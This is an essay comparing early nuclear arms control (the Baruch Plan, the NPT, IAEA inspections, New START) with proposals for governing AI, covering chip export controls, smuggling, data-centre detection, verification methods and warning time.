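Suppose, to use invented figures, that a bomb takes 12 months to build and inspectors come every three months. In the worst case, a programme begins just after a visit and the inspectors find it three months later, which leaves nine months of warning. If a bomb takes only six months, the warning falls to three. Nine months is a reasonable time for diplomacy but a short time to win a war against a major power, and three months is hardly enough for either.

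Patel is right if the steps happen one after another. In the 12-month case, if the other countries spend all nine months on diplomacy and war before they start building, they finish their first bomb in month 24, and the cheat has had a nuclear monopoly for a year.

Rhodes replied that everyone would already have developed the weapon, so they could all rearm at once. If the others start building when the inspectors raise the alarm in month three, they finish in month 15, only three months behind the cheat. With a six-month bomb they finish in month nine, still three months behind. As long as everyone builds at the same speed, the cheat's lead equals the time it took to catch him. More frequent inspections would shorten that lead, but the others have to start rearming during the diplomacy, not after it fails, so a false accusation could lead every country to build bombs.

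A three-month lead could still be dangerous, since a country with two or three bombs might use them on its rivals' unfinished plants. The consultants answered this better than Rhodes did. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the authority's plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know immediately, and the others would have similar plants on their own soil. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. Inspectors would still have to find any secret plants, but a country that cheated would have to build those from scratch.

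Rhodes then suggested to Patel that the problem could also be approached by making an attack slower to launch. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Missouri to Moscow. If both sides stored their warheads ten miles from the missiles and could watch each other, he said, an attack would take about three hours to prepare and deliver. That would give leaders more time to discover that an alarm was false. But this is a different proposal, because the weapons still exist. It would need constant surveillance, since inspections every three months are too infrequent to catch an attack that takes three hours. In a crisis, each side might also hurry to put its warheads back before the other did.

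Rhodes said that the 1946 plan "might have worked", and a few minutes later that it would not have worked in 1946 "for sure", because the surveillance did not exist. He seems to mean that the design was sound but the surveillance tools came later. The consultants had tried to get around this problem by forbidding countries to mine uranium, enrich it or run plutonium reactors themselves. But they still needed geologists to survey the Soviet Union for uranium, and satellites would not have made Stalin more willing to let the geologists in.

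### What Baruch changed

The published transcript garbles two names in Rhodes's account of the diplomacy. The "German Secretary of State" who boasted of having the bomb in his pocket in 1945 is Byrnes, and the "Sherman" who chose the American negotiator is Truman. Rhodes also places Byrnes's meeting in Geneva instead of London. He says these early talks never got off the ground, which is a little harsh, because after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage, Byrnes took a control proposal to Moscow in December, and Stalin agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

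Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the American plan to that commission. According to Rhodes, Baruch asked Oppenheimer where his army was, and Oppenheimer answered that building a bomb would be an act of war, so other countries would be free to respond. Baruch wanted something firmer, and the plan he presented in June 1946 promised swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, which no country could escape by using its Security Council veto. He also gave mining and refining back to private industry and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step.

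The quarrel over the veto was largely pointless. Acheson and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, both saw that if a major power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The survey mattered more than the veto. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything.

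Rhodes puts much of the blame on Baruch, particularly for refusing to give up the American monopoly until everyone else had signed. But the original plan also kept the United States ahead for years, as Soviet readers could see. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left the timetable to negotiation and assured American readers that if the plan broke down along the way, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

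Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. In December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect.

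### Could any version have won Stalin over?

James Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed the approach of Acheson and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Stimson had once thought of the bomb as an American "master card", but after Hiroshima he wanted international control.

The Soviet evidence points the other way. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020), the historian David Holloway examines cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. This apparent concession came a few weeks after a Soviet scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position seemed weak because it appeared to reject verification. Holloway does not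 think the cables show that Stalin believed an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes and that removing just one would not have prevented it. The hardest to remove was a conflict between openness and safety. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and so where to bomb. Better diplomacy would not have changed that. They think success would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of roughly equal strength. They wrote the study for people thinking about AI, and they warn that it covers a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result.

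Bohr's defenders can fairly say that nobody tested his proposal. In 1944 the United States and the Soviet Union were allies, the Americans had no bomb to give up, and Stalin had not yet started his crash programme. Telling Stalin would have revealed less than Roosevelt and Churchill feared, since Soviet spies had already reported the project. But a formal message from Roosevelt also carried a risk, because Soviet leaders showed little urgency about the bomb before Hiroshima and the message might have convinced them sooner that it was real.

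I think Bohr was right that the Allies should have raised the subject early, but doing so probably would not have prevented the arms race. Bohr's plan required Stalin to open Soviet factories and military sites to foreigners, and Stalin opposed foreign inspectors of any kind. An early approach might have removed one source of distrust, but the quarrels over Poland, Germany and Iran would still have followed.

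A later Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did accept some of what Bohr wanted. In the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel describes how Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's chief technical adviser on nuclear arms control, helped to open Soviet nuclear weapons and missile-defence programmes to international scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. Von Hippel believes this helped to end the arms race. The episode is good evidence for Bohr's view that openness can help bring about agreement, but by then the two sides had built tens of thousands of warheads.

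## Which parts of nuclear arms control carry over to AI?

Bohr's open world never came about, but governments later agreed to some limits on nuclear weapons. Of these, Rhodes and Patel talked most about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Rhodes thinks it offered a good deal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them, and in return they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Rhodes says the nuclear powers have never kept that promise.

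The Non-Proliferation Treaty may get too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Swedish scientists told Rhodes they had once wanted a few small bombs to slow a Soviet tank advance. They gave up when the Soviet Union developed hydrogen bombs, because two of those would destroy Sweden. So Sweden had a reason to stop before it signed the treaty. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today, but the treaty may not explain the whole difference, because Rhodes points out that people at the time assumed any country able to build a bomb would do so.

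The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a first term of 25 years. Rhodes says it nearly collapsed in 1995 because the nuclear powers had broken their side of the deal, and he credits Tom Graham, an American diplomat who spent two years visiting capitals to win votes for a permanent extension. But the treaty could not have ended that year, because its members could choose only between a permanent extension and one or more further fixed terms. Rhodes also says President George H. W. Bush halved the American arsenal after the vote. Bush announced his large cuts in 1991 and left office two years before the vote, so the cuts probably helped to win the extension.

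Rhodes's other, physical explanation is that bomb material is "damned hard" to make and a government can guard it. If ordinary uranium ore could explode, no treaty would have helped much.

### Who counts the warheads?

Rhodes told Patel that the world still had 30,000 to 40,000 nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists put the number at about 12,500 in early 2023. He also said the Soviet Union had 75,000 at the height of the Cold War, but the world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986.

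When Patel asked how many warheads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for, Rhodes answered "All" and said its inspectors could go anywhere without asking. But the agency does not count the nuclear powers' warheads. It mainly checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian material to make them. The recognised nuclear powers volunteered some of their commercial plants for inspection, mainly to reassure other countries that being inspected would not put them at a disadvantage in business. Rhodes also credited the agency with sensors that can detect a small explosion on the other side of the world. He seems to have meant the 300-station network run by a separate body, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Organization, which detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests.

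The IAEA's record is good but not perfect. Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while in the NPT, although seven tried. North Korea left the treaty several years before it had a bomb. The original inspection agreements concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, and the shock led governments to draw up stronger agreements that make it easier for inspectors to visit undeclared sites. Almost no country has tried to cheat under the stronger agreements, so they are largely untested. Of the 132 countries that had accepted them by 2021, there were 60 where the agency had not finished checking for undeclared activities.

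The United States and Russia counted each other's long-range weapons themselves. Their last treaty, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty three months before Patel released the interview.

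New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the American or Russian arsenal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, but according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents pledged to talk about nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The NPT still forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, and a 1963 treaty still bans tests in the atmosphere.

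The limits lapsed because the governments did not agree on new ones. The inspections had mostly worked, and Baker finds no widely accepted case of either side trying to keep far more strategic weapons than these treaties allowed. An AI treaty could lapse in the same way even if its designers solved every technical problem of verification (checking that the other parties are keeping the agreement).

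### Uranium and chips

Groves tried to control the bomb through its raw material. He believed high-grade uranium ore was scarce and set up a company to corner the world supply. Rhodes doesn't know why Groves didn't realise that a country as large as the Soviet Union would have some ore of its own. The Soviets had rich deposits in Kazakhstan, and their teams also raced American ones to seize barrels of ore left in Germany.

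The American government's export controls on AI chips have a narrower supply to restrict than controls on uranium ore, because many countries have uranium in the ground but very few companies can make an advanced chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and just three firms make the high-speed memory used with them. In this respect, chips are more like enriched uranium than ore. But about 20 million leading AI chips already exist, most of them privately owned, and their owners can resell them.

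Some AI chips have gone to China. Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He had not acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls.

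McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, had mainly hoped to learn how many chips had gone to China, but Huang did not say. McGuire describes Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had $5.7 million in cash and no experience of running data centres at the end of 2023. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers did not need a licence to supply it because on paper it was a Singapore company. Investigators still have to establish whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed might be a front for Chinese buyers.

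A Chinese developer may be able to use American chips over the internet without smuggling them, whereas nobody can build a bomb with uranium that stays in another country. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott's opening remarks, in which he mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On 16 November the administration banned China from renting large quantities of the chips that it may not buy. It also began to require licences for exports to Indonesia, Brazil and the three countries in those reports.

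The controls could still slow China down despite smuggling, if most of the chips stay out. Without a figure for how many get through, outsiders can't tell whether that is happening. Groves's plan failed because the Soviet Union had its own supply of uranium. If Chinese factories learn to make chips as good as Nvidia's, the American controls will fail in the same way, even if they are well enforced.

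### What makes chips harder to find

IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and find traces of uranium even after nuclear work has stopped. They took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Chips emit no radiation and leave no such traces, so anyone searching for a hidden data centre has to look for its cooling equipment and electricity use, or find somebody who will talk.

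Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, because it uses about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The research group Epoch AI has so far located the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace more than three-quarters of the chips to an owner. If a government were hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice.

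The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics and has hardly changed since 1945, but the number of chips needed to train a given AI model falls as researchers find better methods. As an invented example, suppose a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips to train this year, and better methods cut that number to a third each year. After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, which satellites can only just find, and after three years fewer than 4,000. An AI treaty with a fixed limit on chips would therefore get weaker every year unless its members kept lowering the limit, and each reduction would give inspectors many more buildings to check.

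Models are also much easier to steal than bombs. A stolen bomb is a single weapon that its owner knows is missing, but a trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without removing anything and run it on as many chips as he can get. Even without the file, a rival can learn a good deal from a model by training its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Chip controls could not undo a theft, but they would still limit how many copies the thief could run.

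Private companies, not governments, own the leading models. A treaty could still cover them, since the NPT already covers privately owned power stations through the governments that license them. The bigger obstacle is that a government might not know what its own companies have built, and so could not declare it accurately.

### An IAEA for AI?

The day before Patel released the interview, Ilya Sutskever and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would eventually need something like an IAEA. Researchers have since debated this idea at length. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for combinations of nuclear and AI terms, then checked the reference lists of the selected works.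 She excluded works that discussed the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

Some of the works study how a dangerous technology emerges and how people first try to control it. Others cover the risk of conflict between rival powers, international institutions and agreements, or safety rules within a single country. The works on domestic safety rules are the most optimistic. They include a proposal, based on a principle from nuclear power regulation, that a developer must show the risks are below a set level before going ahead.

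Most works that discuss an IAEA for AI also describe serious problems with it. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. Software changes fast and is much harder to monitor than uranium, and an international agency might take years to respond to something that AI companies did in months. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas after Hiroshima everybody could see what the bomb did.

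Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Nuclear history gives people a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, which helps them say exactly how AI is different. They can also learn from policies that failed, such as the Baruch Plan. Bold proposals become easier to discuss because serious people once backed one, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. She also thinks it is useful to find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

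She is right about the warnings, but her method can't show that nuclear history is a better guide than anything else. She left out works that did not study a nuclear case closely, which excluded many of the people most likely to find the analogy unhelpful. If the similarities and the differences both count in favour of the comparison, it is hard to see what would count against it. A fairer test would be whether people who study nuclear history make better proposals than people who study aviation or banking.

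The NPT's bargain may be hard to copy for AI. The treaty could offer countries civilian technology because a power station runs on uranium enriched to only about 5 per cent, far below what a bomb needs. Even that separation was never very secure, since the same machines can enrich uranium further. Chips for Peace, a proposal in Hatz's review, would have countries regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and restrict chips for countries that stay out. But useful and dangerous AI may not be separable at all, because a model that is good at finding and fixing faults in software can also help people to attack it. A country that accepted the bargain would get either the dangerous technology or a weaker version of the useful one.

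### How would anyone check?

Baker is more hopeful about verification than most critics of the IAEA model. He looks only at rules for training large models on thousands of specialised chips, and concludes that the foreseeable problems could become no worse than those governments managed with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so countries should be able to declare their data centres. But engineers would first have to find a secure and affordable way to check what chips are doing without exposing a company's models and data.

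Two years later, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) set out six ways to check compliance. Chips could keep secure records of their own work. Separate devices could intercept the data that passes between chips, or measure how much power they use, and inspectors could compare the results with what the company had declared. The other three methods rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying. These could start almost at once, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. The technical methods might be more reliable, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of them.

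Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they needed to very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. This is a demanding condition, which Stalin would not have met.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a way round this problem in 2025. As Hatz summarises it, each major power would be able to attack the infrastructure that its rivals' AI depends on, so none would dare rush to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

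Sabotage does not need a treaty, and governments have used it before. The Allies attacked the heavy-water plant in Norway, and Israel bombed a site in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely a secret reactor. But neither target belonged to a country that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The comparison with the Cold War is also weaker than the name suggests, because a government that threatens to retaliate can wait until it is attacked, whereas one that threatens sabotage has to act first. It must find the project and judge that it is close to success. If a rival can hide tens of thousands of chips, the saboteur may act too late or hit the wrong building. An attack that destroys the chips may also miss a copy of the model stored somewhere else.

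Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, give a reason to doubt that the major powers are ready for such a balance. They argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. They don't expect a similar basis for agreement on AI until the powers share a view of what stability would look like. Their argument is about agreements, but it applies at least as strongly to threats, because a threat of sabotage deters only if both sides know which projects would provoke an attack, and the two sides have not agreed on that.

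### Does warning time get shorter?

AI can change a great deal in the six months or a year of warning that Rhodes hoped for from the 1946 plan. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR finds that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach about 27 hours. If the trend continued, that would grow about threefold in six months, to 85 hours, and tenfold in a year, to 270 hours.

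Faster AI progress would shorten warning time because diplomacy wouldn't speed up with it. Inspectors who found a forbidden project six months late might find a far more capable system than the one they were looking for. Negotiators who spent a year agreeing on a response could be discussing a model that was already out of date. Uranium enrichment is more predictable, since a plant of a known size takes a known time to make enough material for a bomb.

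But METR's figures describe the tasks a finished model can do. They don't measure how long a secret project would take to build one, or how much warning there would be. A model that can handle tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous, and nobody has shown which time horizon would be equivalent to a working bomb. The trend also comes from models that companies train openly with enormous numbers of chips. A hidden project with fewer chips might progress much more slowly, while one that started from a stolen model could skip most of the work and give almost no warning.

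### Who has the right to inspect AI today?

The European Union has gone furthest toward inspecting AI. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). These powers apply only to companies that want to sell in Europe. The Act does not cover military AI and would not cover a secret government project. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research also puts a company's internal testing out of reach.

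The White House Accord, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These auditors may find things that a company's own staff would miss, but the companies hire them, and foreign governments have no right to send their own auditors.

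Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves them room to skip it. The United States and China did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal creates no inspection rights, but the framework might if governments agreed to one.

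Nuclear inspections also started small. Baker points out that international inspectors at first checked only research reactors, and that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments could expand quickly if they became more worried. The EU's powers over companies could be such a start, but the American and Chinese governments would still have to let inspectors into their own data centres.
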